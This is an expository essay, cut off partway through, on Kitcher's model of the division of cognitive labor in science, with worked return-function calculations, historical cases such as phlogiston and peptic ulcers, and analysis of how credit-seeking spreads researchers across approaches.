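# Division of cognitive labor in science and the optimal spread of research approaches

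## Why a research community may do worse when everyone backs the best idea

The division of cognitive labor is how members of a research community spread themselves across different approaches to a problem. For example, when several laboratories look for the cause of a disease, most may pursue the explanation that doctors already accept, while a few pursue one that doctors doubt. Philosophers of science ask which spread gives the community its best chance of finding the answer, and why scientists who each decide for themselves would ever arrive at it. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, named the subject, gave it a mathematical form, and introduced it with a story about eighteenth-century chemists.

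In the early 1770s almost every chemist in Europe explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that burning bodies were thought to give off. Antoine-Laurent Lavoisier's "new chemistry" explained burning as a combination with oxygen, and by 1804 it had replaced the phlogiston theory. Kitcher imagines the change happening in a single day, April 23, 1787. Just before noon, the evidence supports phlogiston to degree 0.51 and the new chemistry to degree 0.49. At noon Lavoisier performs an important experiment that reverses the two values. The chemists are all rational, so they all switch to the new chemistry once they hear the result.

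No chemist in this story makes a mistake. Kitcher asks what a "philosopher-monarch", a ruler who assigns scientists to theories and wants the community to reach the truth in the end, would think of it. Nobody works on the new chemistry in the morning or on phlogiston in the afternoon, although both theories have almost even chances all day. If the 0.51 is read as a probability, there is a 49 percent chance that the entire workforce is developing the wrong theory after noon. The experiment changed the evidence by only two hundredths, but every chemist switched theories. Kitcher's ruler would have preferred that some chemists saw the merits of the theories less clearly, because their slowness would have delayed the consensus.

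A post on the web forum LessWrong, *research motivations and the division of cognitive labor*, objects that rational chemists who faced probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 would suspend judgment and explore both theories. The objection is fair, but it helps only near a tie, and Kitcher holds that the same problem can arise when the evidence is lopsided. In 1980, for example, doctors agreed that excess acid caused peptic ulcers, and a well-known 1954 study had suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. Marshall and Warren looked for a bacterial cause anyway, and the work eventually won them a Nobel Prize. Fleisher (2022), in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons*, suggests that before they began, a reasonable observer might have given the bacterial theory a probability of about 0.15, while almost no researchers were working on it. The 0.15 is Fleisher's idealization, not a measured value.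 Still, few people would suspend judgment at 0.85 against 0.15, and a profession that leaves the less likely theory unexplored seems to be taking an unnecessary risk.

Kitcher's argument does not need exact figures either. One can replace the 0.49 with a range of values below one half and still want a minority of scientists to stay with the theory. He takes no position on whether there is an objective measure of evidence. He claims that a community sometimes benefits from disagreement even when all its members could reasonably agree that one theory is worse than the other.

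Chemistry and geology both offer examples of scientists who kept working on a theory that had little support. By the 1790s only a handful of chemists, including Joseph Priestley, were still trying to revive the phlogiston theory, and they failed. Kitcher accepts that Priestley was probably unreasonable to persist for so long, but thinks it was no bad thing for chemistry that someone gave the old theory every chance. In the 1920s and 1930s, Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift seemed to face insuperable difficulties, since geophysicists had apparently shown that moving a continent would take impossibly large forces. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory, and decades later geologists came to accept that continents move.

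Kitcher argues that if the evidence of the time allowed reasonable people to either accept or reject continental drift, geology would have done better with a more equal division than the one it had. If the geophysical arguments instead made drift implausible, a small minority in its favor looks about right, but du Toit's choice to join it was irrational. In either case, good individual judgment does not produce the division that geology needed.

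These cases are limited evidence. People remember du Toit because continental drift was eventually accepted, and they mostly forget the holdouts who spent years on theories that failed. The examples make it plausible that a stubborn minority can be worth having, but they don't show how large it should be.

### Believing a theory and working on it

An obvious way out is to separate belief from pursuit. Believing a theory means holding it true, while pursuing it means spending working time testing, extending or repairing it. The philosopher Larry Laudan drew this distinction in 1977, and Fischer's *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* quotes his remark that scientists often work on theories "patently less acceptable, less worthy of belief, than their rivals". On this view, all the chemists of 1787 could believe in the new chemistry at once while a third of them went on working on phlogiston.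 The community would still have the division of labor it needs, since that depends on how its members spend their time.

Kitcher replies that the distinction between believing a theory and pursuing it gives no chemist a reason to join that third. A chemist presumably believes the better-supported theory because she wants true beliefs. The same aim should lead her to work on that theory, since work on a doctrine that is probably false will probably produce more falsehood. She has a reason to work on the other theory only when she considers what her colleagues are doing and sees that the stronger theory already has plenty of people working on it.

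Nyrup, in a doctoral thesis at Durham University, finds Kitcher's premise unconvincing. First, testing a false theory by reliable methods will probably show that it is false, which is itself a truth. Second, an untried theory may lead to many more discoveries than a well-established one, which may have little left to find. The nineteenth-century chemist Berzelius, for instance, worked extensively on atomic weights while listing the difficulties of the atomic theory. He was trying to find out whether chemists should accept it. Nyrup allows that the premise is more plausible where scientists use parts of a doubtful theory, such as its experimental procedures, to solve some further problem, and notes that Kitcher's own later examples are of that sort.

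Nyrup seems right that a lone inquirer can have good reasons to work on a theory she doubts. But his correction leaves most of Kitcher's problem unsolved. If the chemists all have the same information and rank theories in the same way, by promise instead of by evidence, they will all choose the most promising one and repeat the stampede of 1787 with a different theory. Nyrup answers by distinguishing the judgment that *someone* should work on a theory from the judgment that a particular scientist should. A community can then call several theories worth pursuing at once. That is sensible, but it does not settle who should work on which theory, or how many people should work on each.

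Fleisher goes further and counts neglect itself as a reason to work on a theory. Neglect is some evidence against the theory, since other competent people have presumably passed it over, but adding a researcher to it also improves the division of labor. Marshall and Warren had such a reason in 1980. A scientist can act on this reason only if she knows how her colleagues are divided among theories and cares about the field's success as well as her own. This is close to what Kitcher calls an altruistic ideal of rationality, though he doubts that philosophers have traditionally meant this by "rationality."

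Kitcher credits this question to the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn's *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* lists five marks of a good theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Scientists share these standards, he argues, but the standards are imprecise and often conflict. The oxygen theory accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which the phlogiston theory had scarcely tried to do. The phlogiston theory could explain why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do, and the oxygen theory could not. Chemists had to decide which success mattered more, and they could disagree without breaking any rule. Kuhn thought such differences useful to science because they keep a community from switching theories all at once.

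Limits on communication have a similar effect. *Societies of Minds* (Thagard, 1993) compares a scientific community to a network of computers that exchange messages slowly and incompletely. Results take months or years to reach a journal, some scientists withhold their data, and nobody can read everything. Scientists who reason identically will then make different decisions because they know different things. Kitcher's story leaves out much of this, since every chemist hears of the noon experiment after only a short delay. Chance differences in judgment and communication produce some spread, but there is no reason to expect them to produce the right amount, and they left almost nobody pursuing the bacterial theory of ulcers.

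### The terms of the problem

An *approach* is a way of attacking a research problem. Weisberg (2010), in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, includes the questions a scientist asks, the instruments and techniques she uses to gather data, her methods of analysis, and the background theory she uses to interpret the results. Kitcher uses coarser units, such as a whole theory or a general method. The *favored approach* is the one the community judges most likely to succeed, and a *long shot* is one it judges much less likely to succeed.

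The *return function* R(n) is the probability that an approach delivers the answer if n researchers work on it. It starts at zero and rises as researchers join, leveling off toward a *ceiling* p, the limit it approaches as the workforce grows. Kitcher calls this ceiling the method's "intrinsic prospects". A ceiling of 0.6 means that even an unlimited workforce would leave a 40 percent chance of failure, because the approach may be the wrong one for the problem. In practice, adding researchers does not always raise R(n). Kitcher reports a counterexample from the philosopher Stephen Stich, in which a crowd of researchers observing sensitive organisms in the field may disturb the behavior they came to see.

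The *marginal return* is how much one more researcher raises an approach's chance of success. Suppose, for illustration, that nine researchers work on the favored approach, which gives it a 40 percent chance of success, and that a tenth would raise this to 42 percent. A long shot has a 5 percent chance with one researcher and none without. If the tenth researcher asks which approach is likelier to succeed, she compares 42 percent with 5 and joins the favored one, and the community's chance of an answer is 42 percent. If she asks where she would add more, she compares 2 percentage points with 5 and takes the long shot. The community's chance is then 45 percent if the two approaches cannot both succeed, or 43 percent if their outcomes are independent. Weisberg describes the first question as the classical norm for a truth-seeker, but in this example following it lowers the community's chance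 of an answer.

The *community optimum* is the allocation of researchers that maximizes the community's chance of reaching its goal. The definition doesn't specify the goal, but Kitcher mentions several candidates, including finding a complete true story of the world and solving as many problems as possible. Weisberg adds that a community may want its answer in the shortest time or at the lowest cost. For simplicity, Kitcher assumes that all scientists share one goal and one way of ranking the approaches. The best allocation may put everyone on the favored approach if the workforce is small or if the long shot's maximum chance of success is very low. Kitcher gives formulas for when this happens.

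### Different work and different rules for choosing work

The *spread of approaches* in a research community is the variety in what its members work on, with some on the favored approach and others on long shots. *Diversity of strategies* is the variety in the rules they use to choose their work. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) simulated scientists with different rules on an epistemic landscape. Each point on this map is an approach, and its height is the significance of what that approach would reveal. "Controls" ignore what others have found, "followers" lean toward approaches that others have explored, and "mavericks" avoid those approaches.

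A community of only mavericks has no diversity of strategies, since everyone follows the same rule, but that rule tends to scatter them over many approaches. A community with a mixture of rules may still crowd onto one approach. Kitcher's argument is about spread, and it doesn't require the chemists of 1787 to think differently from one another. They could all follow a single rule, such as "go where you add most", and still divide among approaches.

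Later authors disagree mainly about the value of diverse search strategies. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, separate the question of which strategy works well from whether mixing strategies helps, and they argue that Weisberg and Muldoon had not shown that mixing helps. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, built a different landscape model in which dividing scientists into explorers and followers does help. Pöyhönen (2016), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, found a benefit only when the problems are hard enough. None of these findings would by itself overturn Kitcher's case for spreading scientists across approaches, and proving that case would not show that scientists should follow different rules.

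Kitcher's monarch has "an unerring eye" for the merits of theories and complete control of the scientific workforce, but still needs to know which allocation of scientists is best. A community without such a ruler also needs something to bring that allocation about. Kitcher suggests that baser motives might do this, such as ambition, which science encourages by giving nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. It is also unclear who in such a community would have the information to find the best allocation. Kitcher assumes that scientists know the probabilities, and defends this as an idealization of rough judgments they already make, for example that too many people are using a certain method. Weisberg considers it a weakness of such models that every scientist in them must know what every other scientist is doing.

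A single directed project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, raises all three questions because one director would allocate the researchers whom rival developers now allocate separately. The director would have much of the monarch's control without the monarch's unerring judgment, and would have to replace whatever spread of approaches the rivalry had produced.

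## How many researchers each approach should get

Kitcher looks for the best allocation in a small invented case. A community of chemists wants to find the structure of a very important molecule, which he calls VIM. They can use X-ray photographs to rule out ways the atoms might be bonded, or they can guess at a structure and build models. Everybody agrees that a chemist is more likely to find the structure with X-rays, so they all use X-rays. Kitcher writes that they "are still working on the problem", because only model building could have solved it.

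The philosopher-monarch has N chemists and assigns n of them to X-rays, the favored approach, and the other N − n to model building, the long shot. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two approaches cannot both succeed, so the community's chance of an answer is the sum R1(n) + R2(N − n), where R1 and R2 are the return functions of the two approaches. The monarch wants the n that maximizes this sum. The best n depends on the shape of the return functions, and Kitcher tries two shapes.

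### When each researcher adds less than the one before

The simpler return function is

R(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the approach's ceiling, e is the constant 2.718..., and k measures how quickly the approach responds to additional researchers. Each newcomer closes the same fraction of the remaining gap to the ceiling. With k = 0.05 that fraction is about 5 percent. If the ceiling is 0.5, the first researcher adds 2.4 percentage points to the chance of success, the tenth adds 1.6, and the fiftieth adds 0.2.

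People who plan searches at sea use the same mathematics. Hong (2022), in *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans*, traces the theory to work that Koopman began publishing in 1946, and an exponential function of this kind is standard in it. Imagine a ship lost in one of two areas. The ceiling p is the probability that the ship is in a given area, and 1 − e^(−kn) is the chance that n search planes find it if it is there. More planes cannot raise p. Because the ship is in only one area, the two searches cannot both succeed.

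At the best allocation, moving one researcher from either approach to the other gains nothing, which means that the marginal returns are equal. The marginal return is p1·k·e^(−kn) on the favored approach and p2·k·e^(−k(N−n)) on the long shot. Setting these equal, canceling k and taking logarithms gives

ln p1 − kn = ln p2 − k(N − n)

and solving for n gives Kitcher's result:

n = (kN + ln p1 − ln p2) / 2k

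The idea of comparing marginal gains is much older than Kitcher's paper. Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, describes an 1879 model of research project selection in which the American philosopher Peirce used a ratio of marginal utilities.

Kitcher leaves his formula in symbols, so the numbers here are illustrative. With 100 researchers, k = 0.05, and ceilings of 0.5 for the favored approach and 0.3 for the long shot, the formula gives n = (5 + 0.51)/0.1, or about 55, which leaves 45 for the long shot. The community's chance of an answer is then 0.47 + 0.27 = 0.74, compared with 0.50 if everyone worked on the favored approach.

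The gain is large because the favored approach is so crowded when everyone works on it. Its hundredth researcher adds less than 0.02 of a percentage point, while the first researcher on the long shot adds about 1.5 points. Moving ten people to the long shot raises the chance of an answer from 0.50 to 0.61. Near the optimum in this example, the exact numbers hardly matter. An even split gives 0.734 and the best split gives 0.736, so assigning five people too many to the long shot makes little difference.

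Rearranging the formula shows that the favored approach should have (ln p1 − ln p2)/k more researchers than the long shot, a difference that does not depend on N. In this example, the difference is about ten people. If the monarch hires researchers one at a time, the first eleven should join the favored approach, the twelfth should start on the long shot, and later hires should alternate. A field of 1,000 would divide into about 505 and 495.

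Half of a large field should work on the long shot because the favored approach has run out of useful work, and those researchers would have accomplished almost nothing by staying on it. Their number is therefore a poor guide to how much the long shot is worth. If its ceiling were 0.05 instead of 0.3, the long shot should still get 27 of the 100 researchers, but they would raise the community's chance of an answer by less than three percentage points. The field might then do better to send some of them to another problem, an option the model does not include.

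If k is instead 0.005, both approaches respond a tenth as quickly. The formula then gives n = 101, more researchers than the community has, so everyone should work on the favored approach. Kitcher's condition for dividing the community is that ln p1 − ln p2 be smaller than kN. Here the left side is 0.51 and the right side is 0.50, so the condition narrowly fails. The hundredth researcher on the favored approach adds 0.152 percentage points, while the first on the long shot would add 0.150. Even with 100 people, the favored approach has only a 20 percent chance of success, far below its ceiling of 50 percent, so each of them still has useful work to do.

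Kitcher concludes that a community should divide when it is large, when approaches respond quickly to effort, or when their ceilings are close together. The time available may also matter. If a researcher's contribution builds up steadily over the years, a community with ten times as long to work would have ten times the k, which would turn the second example into the first. A community with a near deadline would then have more reason to concentrate than one that can wait. Kitcher sets this complication aside by assuming that the ratios between the approaches' chances stay the same over any period.

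He also notes that one approach might respond faster than the other, although his formula uses a single k. If the favored approach keeps its k of 0.05 and the long shot has a k of only 0.02, marginal returns are equal with 49 researchers on the favored approach and 51 on the long shot. The slower approach gets more people than before because it takes more of them to use up its potential. If its k were low enough, however, the long shot would get nobody.

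### Without diminishing returns

The split in these examples comes from diminishing returns. Suppose instead that every researcher on the favored approach adds 0.5 percentage points, whether she is the first or the hundredth, and that every researcher on the long shot adds 0.3. All 100 researchers together would still bring either approach exactly to its old ceiling. But moving one person from the favored approach to the long shot now always lowers the chance of an answer by 0.2 points. With everyone on the favored approach the chance is 50 percent, and with a 55 to 45 split it is 41 percent. The best allocation therefore puts everyone on the favored approach. Mathematicians call this a corner solution, because it lies at the edge of what is possible. Uncertainty about which approach is right justifies a division of labor only if each added researcher also contributes less as the favored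 approach fills up.

There is fairly good reason to expect returns to diminish as more researchers join an approach. In a post on returns to research, Cotton-Barratt calls diminishing marginal returns a mainstream view, though not a universal one, and gives the usual explanation that researchers take the easiest opportunities first. The effect is harder to measure. Michael Lauer and colleagues compared the funding of investigators supported by the US National Institutes of Health with the impact of their research, found decreasing returns, and proposed capping the support one investigator could hold. A case study by Calling Bullshit, a site about misleading uses of data, argues that plotting the figures on logarithmic scales contributed to incorrect inferences. That dispute concerns funding for individuals, so it offers little evidence of how quickly returns fall as an approach gains researchers.

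### When an approach needs a critical mass

Kitcher himself suspects that the exponential function "may not be at all realistic". Perhaps an approach makes little progress until enough people work on it, then improves quickly, and finally levels off. To represent such an S-shaped curve he uses

R(n) = p(3n² − 2n³/sN) / s²N² when n is less than sN

R(n) = p when n is sN or more

In these formulas, s is the share of the whole workforce that an approach needs to reach its ceiling. If s is 0.7 and there are 100 researchers, an approach reaches its ceiling at 70, and further recruits add nothing. Kitcher writes this share as k, but it is a different quantity from the k above.

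The formula is simpler if x is the number of researchers divided by the number that saturates the approach. Then R = p × g(x), where g(x) = 3x² − 2x³. The curve is flat at x = 0, steepest at x = ½, and flat again at x = 1.

When s is below ½, the community has enough people to saturate both approaches, and it should do so. When s is between ½ and 1, it can saturate only one, and may do better by saturating neither. Suppose there are 100 researchers, s = 0.7, and the ceilings are 0.5 and 0.4. Saturating the favored approach takes 70 people and leaves 30 for the long shot, for a total chance of 0.66. But the last few of those 70 add almost nothing, while adding people to the long shot would still raise its chance substantially. The best split is 54 to 46, which leaves both approaches below their ceilings but gives a total chance of 0.43 + 0.29 = 0.72.

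A token effort is worth very little here. One researcher on the long shot would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of success, ten would have a 2 percent chance, and twenty would have an 8 percent chance. With the exponential function, by contrast, the first person on the long shot was the most valuable. A community that wants to keep an approach alive therefore needs to know whether a few people can make progress on it or only a large team can.

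As s rises, dividing the workforce becomes less and less worthwhile. At s = 0.95 the best split is 80 to 20, and it beats full concentration by about one percentage point. At s = 1 and above, everyone belongs on the favored approach. Kitcher states this without proof, but the algebra is short. If the two approaches have x and y of their saturating workforces, then

g(x + y) − g(x) − g(y) = 6xy(1 − x − y)

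When s is at least 1, the community can saturate at most one approach, so x + y is at most 1 and the right side cannot be negative. Two teams on separate approaches of equal promise would then do no better than if they worked together on one of them. Both should therefore work on the favored approach, since it has the higher ceiling.

Economists have found the same threshold in an investment problem. *Resource Allocation When Projects Have Ranges of Increasing Returns* (Bobtcheff, Gollier and Zeckhauser, 2007) studies an investor who divides a budget among projects with S-shaped returns. For two identical projects whose curves are symmetric around their steepest point, it proves that the whole budget should go to one project until the budget exceeds twice the amount at which the curve is steepest. Kitcher's curve is steepest at half the saturating workforce, so this threshold is the saturating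 workforce, or s = 1.

Their results for unequal projects show that simple rules can mislead. In one example, the larger project needs twice the money to make the same progress and pays 1.8 times as much. As the budget grows, the investor should fund only the small project, then both, then only the large one, and finally both again. The same approach may therefore deserve support in a small field but none in a somewhat larger one.

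Bobtcheff and colleagues think S-shaped returns are common in research and development. They argue that a small sum will not produce a sophisticated invention, and that beyond a certain point more money adds little. They cite data on firms' research spending and patents as evidence. Their view seems plausible for work that depends on a large instrument or a big team, but less so for model building in chemistry, where one or two people might get far. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) argues that society generally benefits from parallel projects, unless increasing returns to scale outweigh the benefits of diversification.

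### When both approaches might succeed

Under the assumptions so far, the two approaches could not both succeed. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that this is sometimes true of basic research, where there may be only one right way to proceed and nobody knows in advance which it is. But X-rays and model building could both reveal a molecule's structure. Kitcher says that allowing for this makes the algebra much longer but doesn't change his qualitative conclusions.

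Suppose the two outcomes are independent, so that success with one approach makes success with the other neither more nor less likely. The chance of at least one success is then

R1 + R2 − R1·R2

The last term subtracts the cases in which both succeed, because the sum counts them twice. A second success adds no value in this calculation. Dasgupta and Maskin also assume that a repeated discovery adds no value, though they treat independent confirmation of a result as a separate matter. *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013) describes an intermediate case in which two cures for one disease help partly different patients, so together they are worth more than either cure alone but less than their separate values combined.

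The table returns to the first example, with 100 researchers, k = 0.05, and ceilings of 0.5 and 0.3.

| Favored approach | Long shot | Chance of an answer if both cannot succeed | Chance of an answer if outcomes are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.497 | 0.497 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.612 | 0.554 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.680 | 0.587 |
| 70 | 30 | 0.718 | 0.605 |
| 58 | 42 | 0.736 | 0.611 |
| 55 | 45 | 0.736 | 0.611 |
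| 50 | 50 | 0.734 | 0.608 |
| 0 | 100 | 0.298 | 0.298 |

If outcomes are independent, the best allocation puts 58 or 59 researchers on the favored approach instead of 55, and the chance of an answer falls from 0.74 to 0.61. Dividing the workforce still helps, but it raises that chance by 11 percentage points instead of 24.

When both approaches can succeed, work on one matters only if the other fails, which favors concentration. At the 55 to 45 split, the favored approach fails 53 percent of the time and the long shot fails 73 percent of the time. A researcher on the long shot therefore keeps 53 percent of her marginal return, while one on the favored approach keeps 73 percent, so a few people should move to the favored approach. The effect is stronger in small communities. If at most one approach can succeed, the favored one should have about ten researchers before anyone tries the long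 shot, compared with about 17 if the outcomes are independent.

Approaches can overlap even more than this. For example, both methods might require a pure sample of the molecule, and both would fail if nobody could make one. In the extreme case, the approach with the lower chance of success succeeds only when the other does. The chance of an answer is then the larger of R1 and R2, and all 100 researchers should join the favored approach. A monarch choosing a long shot should therefore consider how likely it is to succeed *when the favored approach fails*. Two approaches that rest on the same doubtful assumption give less protection than you would expect from their separate chances.

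### Choosing between theories

A chemist can check a proposed structure for a molecule, but nobody could check the phlogiston theory in the same way. To return to his opening story, Kitcher builds a second model, in which a community must choose between two incompatible theories, T1 and T2. The community can put everyone on T1, the likelier theory, or divide. At some later date, which Kitcher calls "the time of reckoning", one adds up the value of what it has achieved. The model uses these symbols:

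- q1 and q2 are the probabilities that T1 and T2 are true. They add up to 1, and q1 is the larger.
- u1 is the value of having put everyone on a theory that turns out to be true. If that theory turns out to be false, the value is −u1.
- u2 is the value of dividing and settling the dispute. It is positive but smaller than u1. If the dispute remains unsettled, the value is 0.
- p is the chance that a true theory overcomes its current problems when enough scientists work on it. Unlike the ceilings above, it takes for granted that the theory is true.

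Kitcher counts the dispute as settled when one theory overcomes its problems and the other, after a fair trial, does not. He assumes only a true theory can overcome all its problems, so the winning theory is always true. He also assumes the community is large enough to give both theories their best chance.

If everyone works on T1, the expected value is q1·u1 − q2·u1, or (q1 − q2)u1. If the community divides, T1 is true and wins with probability q1·p, and T2 is true and wins with probability q2·p. Since q1 and q2 add up to 1, the expected value is p·u2. Dividing is better when

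p·u2 > (q1 − q2)u1

For the chemists of 1787, q1 − q2 was 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02. If p is 0.5 and u2 is 60 percent of u1, the left side of the inequality is 0.3u1 and the right side is 0.02u1, so the chemists should divide until the probability of the likelier theory passes 0.65. Kitcher likewise concludes that dividing is best unless even a true theory would probably fail to solve its problems, or immediate united action is worth much more than a later settlement.

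The model favors the united community in one respect, because its members receive the full u1 whenever their theory is true, while a divided community's payoff also depends on the true theory overcoming its problems. The case for dividing is therefore somewhat stronger than the inequality suggests.

The loss is harder to defend. Kitcher sets the cost of uniting behind a false theory equal to the benefit of uniting behind a true one. He notes that one can adjust the values to fit particular situations, but he does not pursue this. The extension below is the author's own, not Kitcher's. Let L be the loss from uniting behind a false theory. The expected value of putting everyone on T1 becomes q1·u1 − q2·L, and dividing is better when

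p·u2 > q1·u1 − q2·L

If L equals u1, this is Kitcher's condition. A larger L lowers the right side, so a community may have reason to divide even when one theory is far ahead. The earlier guess gave the bacterial theory of ulcers a probability of 0.15. With the same p and u2 as before, the left side is 0.3u1. If L equals u1, the right side is 0.7u1, so everyone should work on the acid theory. If L is four times u1, the right side drops to 0.25u1 and the profession should divide. The loss might be that large if doctors would otherwise spend decades giving patients treatments that do not cure them.

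Dividing the community is better only if L, the loss from uniting behind the wrong theory, is large enough. With these values of p and u2, L must exceed 0.43 times u1 when the likelier theory has a probability of 0.51, 3.7 times u1 when it has a probability of 0.85, and 13 times u1 when it has a probability of 0.95. If L were zero, because the community would soon notice its mistake and change course, even the chemists of 1787 would do better to stay together. Kitcher's conclusion about them therefore depends on a large enough loss as well as on the nearly even odds.

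A large L does not help the case for dividing if a divided community makes the same mistake. Kitcher rules this out by assuming that disputes never end with the wrong winner, though he admits that ingenuity can keep a false theory looking plausible. Let ε be the probability that a divided community eventually unites behind the false theory and suffers the loss L. Dividing is then better when

p·u2 > q1·u1 − (q2 − ε)L

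The larger loss favors dividing only if ε is smaller than q2, that is, if dividing makes a united mistake less likely. If the minority is too small or has too little influence to change anyone's mind, ε may be close to q2, and the size of L makes little difference.

### What the calculations assume

Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, treat Kitcher's problem as what economists call constrained maximization, in which a planner has a limited resource and a known return on each use of it. The calculations above rely on several such simplifications.

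- The monarch knows the odds. Some errors matter much less than others. If the monarch in the first example thinks the long shot's ceiling is 0.15 when it is really 0.3, the split will be 62 to 38, and the community loses less than half a percentage point. If the monarch thinks k is 0.005 when it is really 0.05, everyone goes to the favored approach and the community loses 24 points. *Herding and the quest for credit* imagines a central planner who works from a best guess of the return functions, but in a new field there may be little basis even for a guess.
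- The approaches are fixed in advance. Nobody invents a third one or combines the two, and the monarch allocates researchers once instead of moving them as results arrive.
- The workforce is fixed, and any researcher can do any job. Kitcher calls the fixed size "surely unreasonable", since a society must also decide how many scientists each field should have and how much to spend on science at all. Retraining is another obstacle. *Some Remarks on the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2015) discusses the practical difficulties of moving scientists from one method to another. An expert in X-ray photography may be a poor model builder, and her first years on the long shot may add less than the formula allows.
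- Everyone can tell a right answer from a wrong one. This is reasonable for the structure of a molecule, which chemists can test against further measurements. Where it fails, adding people to an approach also adds wrong answers that look right, and R(n) no longer measures the chance that the community learns the truth.

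## How competition for credit spreads researchers across approaches

Kitcher imagines a second group of chemists who are also looking for the structure of VIM but are "ruthless egoists". They don't care whether the community finds the structure, but each of them wants the prize for discovering it. Kitcher finds that, without anyone giving them orders, they may divide themselves between X-rays and model building much better than the high-minded chemists, who all chose X-rays.

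### Sharing a prize

Kitcher assumes that if an approach succeeds, everyone working on it is equally likely to win the prize. If n researchers work on an approach and it succeeds with probability R(n), each has a chance of R(n)/n of winning. He compares this to a lottery that becomes more likely to pay out as more people buy tickets, but pays only one ticket holder. A researcher who wants the prize joins the approach where R(n)/n is highest, counting herself among the n.

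An allocation is *stable* if nobody can improve her own chance by switching. With n researchers on the favored approach and N − n on the long shot, this requires two conditions:

R1(n)/n ≥ R2(N − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

R2(N − n)/(N − n) ≥ R1(n + 1)/(n + 1)

Under the first condition, no researcher gains by switching from the favored approach to the long shot, and under the second, none gains by switching the other way. The "+ 1" appears because a researcher who switches adds one to the number of researchers on her new approach.

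In the earlier example, with 100 researchers, k = 0.05, and ceilings of 0.5 and 0.3, each researcher has a 0.50 percent chance of the prize if everyone starts on the favored approach. One who moves alone to the long shot has a 1.46 percent chance, so she moves. Others follow, and the chance for each researcher on the long shot falls as more join. The movement stops with 66 on the favored approach and 34 on the long shot. Switching would then lower a researcher's chance from 0.730 to 0.708 percent if she is on the favored approach, and from 0.721 to 0.720 percent if she is on the long shot.

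This is the only stable allocation in the example, and the community reaches it from any starting point. Although the chemists act selfishly, it gives a 0.73 chance of an answer, compared with 0.50 if everyone works on the favored approach and 0.74 at the community optimum.

Kitcher says that the biologist R. A. Fisher's explanation of sex ratios influenced this argument. When one sex is scarce, parents who produce more of it tend to have more grandchildren, which brings the ratio back toward balance. Similarly, a neglected approach attracts researchers because they would share the prize with fewer rivals.

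The prize-seekers still put 11 too many people on the favored approach. With 66 researchers on it and 34 on the long shot, the last researcher to join the favored approach raises its chance of success by 0.09 percentage points, while another researcher on the long shot would add 0.27 points. If she switched, the community would gain, but her own chance of winning the prize would fall below the 0.730 percent she has now. Most of that 0.730 percent comes from successes that her colleagues would have had without her. Fishing boats on a shared lake create the same problem, since each new boat catches some fish that the others would have caught.

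Kitcher also gives a shortcut for finding the stable allocation. If both approaches are close to their ceilings, a researcher's chance of the prize is about p1/n on the favored approach and p2/(N − n) on the long shot. Setting these equal gives

n = p1N/(p1 + p2)

so researchers divide in proportion to the ceilings. In the example this gives 62.5 instead of 66. The shortcut is off because the long shot isn't close enough to its ceiling. Kitcher's footnote requires e^(−k·p2·N/(p1 + p2)) to be far below 1, and here it is 0.15. With 37.5 researchers, the long shot would still be 15 percent short of its ceiling, compared with 4 percent for the favored approach, so a few more people prefer the favored one.

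In a field of 1,000 researchers, the shortcut works well and gives a split of 625 to 375 for prize-seekers. The best split is about 505 to 495, but moving those 120 people would barely change the chance of an answer, because under either split both approaches are close to their highest possible chance of success.

Competition does worse when the long shot is less promising. The table varies only the long shot's ceiling. The number of researchers stays at 100, k at 0.05, and the favored approach's ceiling at 0.5.

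| Ceiling of the long shot | Best split | Prize-seekers' split | Chance of an answer at the best split | Chance of an answer with prize-seekers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 52 to 48 | 57 to 43 | 0.827 | 0.824 |
| 0.3 | 55 to 45 | 66 to 34 | 0.736 | 0.727 |
| 0.2 | 59 to 41 | 79 to 21 | 0.648 | 0.620 |
| 0.1 | 66 to 34 | 100 to 0 | 0.563 | 0.497 |
| 0.05 | 73 to 27 | 100 to 0 | 0.524 | 0.497 |

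With a ceiling of 0.1, a lone researcher on the long shot would have a 0.488 percent chance of the prize, compared with 0.497 percent if she stayed with the crowd, so she stays. The community would gain almost seven percentage points by sending 34 people to the long shot, but nobody wants to go first. In a field of 200 people, the favored approach would be crowded enough for some of them to leave. The desire for a prize therefore keeps some researchers on a strong second approach, but in a small field it can leave a weaker one untried even when trying it would be worthwhile.

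These calculations assume that researchers know the odds and know how many colleagues are working on each approach, which Muldoon and Weisberg think unrealistic.

Kitcher applies the same reasoning to the choice between two theories. He supposes that scientists want to be remembered as early champions of the winning theory. If T1 is true with probability q1 and T2 with probability q2, and both have enough supporters for a fair trial, these scientists divide in proportion to q1 and q2. A hundred chemists in 1787 would then have split 51 to 49 in favor of phlogiston before Lavoisier's experiment at noon and 51 to 49 against it afterward, so two chemists would have switched theories instead of all of them.

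With Fleisher's illustrative probability of 0.15, the same rule would have put 15 percent of ulcer researchers on the bacterial theory in 1980, but almost nobody was working on it. Perhaps most doctors thought the theory was much less likely than that, or perhaps few thought about the credit they might win by supporting it. Either way, the case shows that the desire for credit does not always produce the spread that Kitcher's model predicts.

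### How a field gets stuck

The results change with Kitcher's S-shaped return function. Suppose an approach needs a share s = 0.3 of the workforce to reach its ceiling, and keep the ceilings at 0.5 and 0.3. The community can then bring both approaches to their ceilings, for a total chance of 0.8, by putting anywhere from 30 to 70 people on the favored one. A 63 to 37 split is in this range and is stable for prize-seekers, so if they reached it, the community would keep its best possible chance of success.

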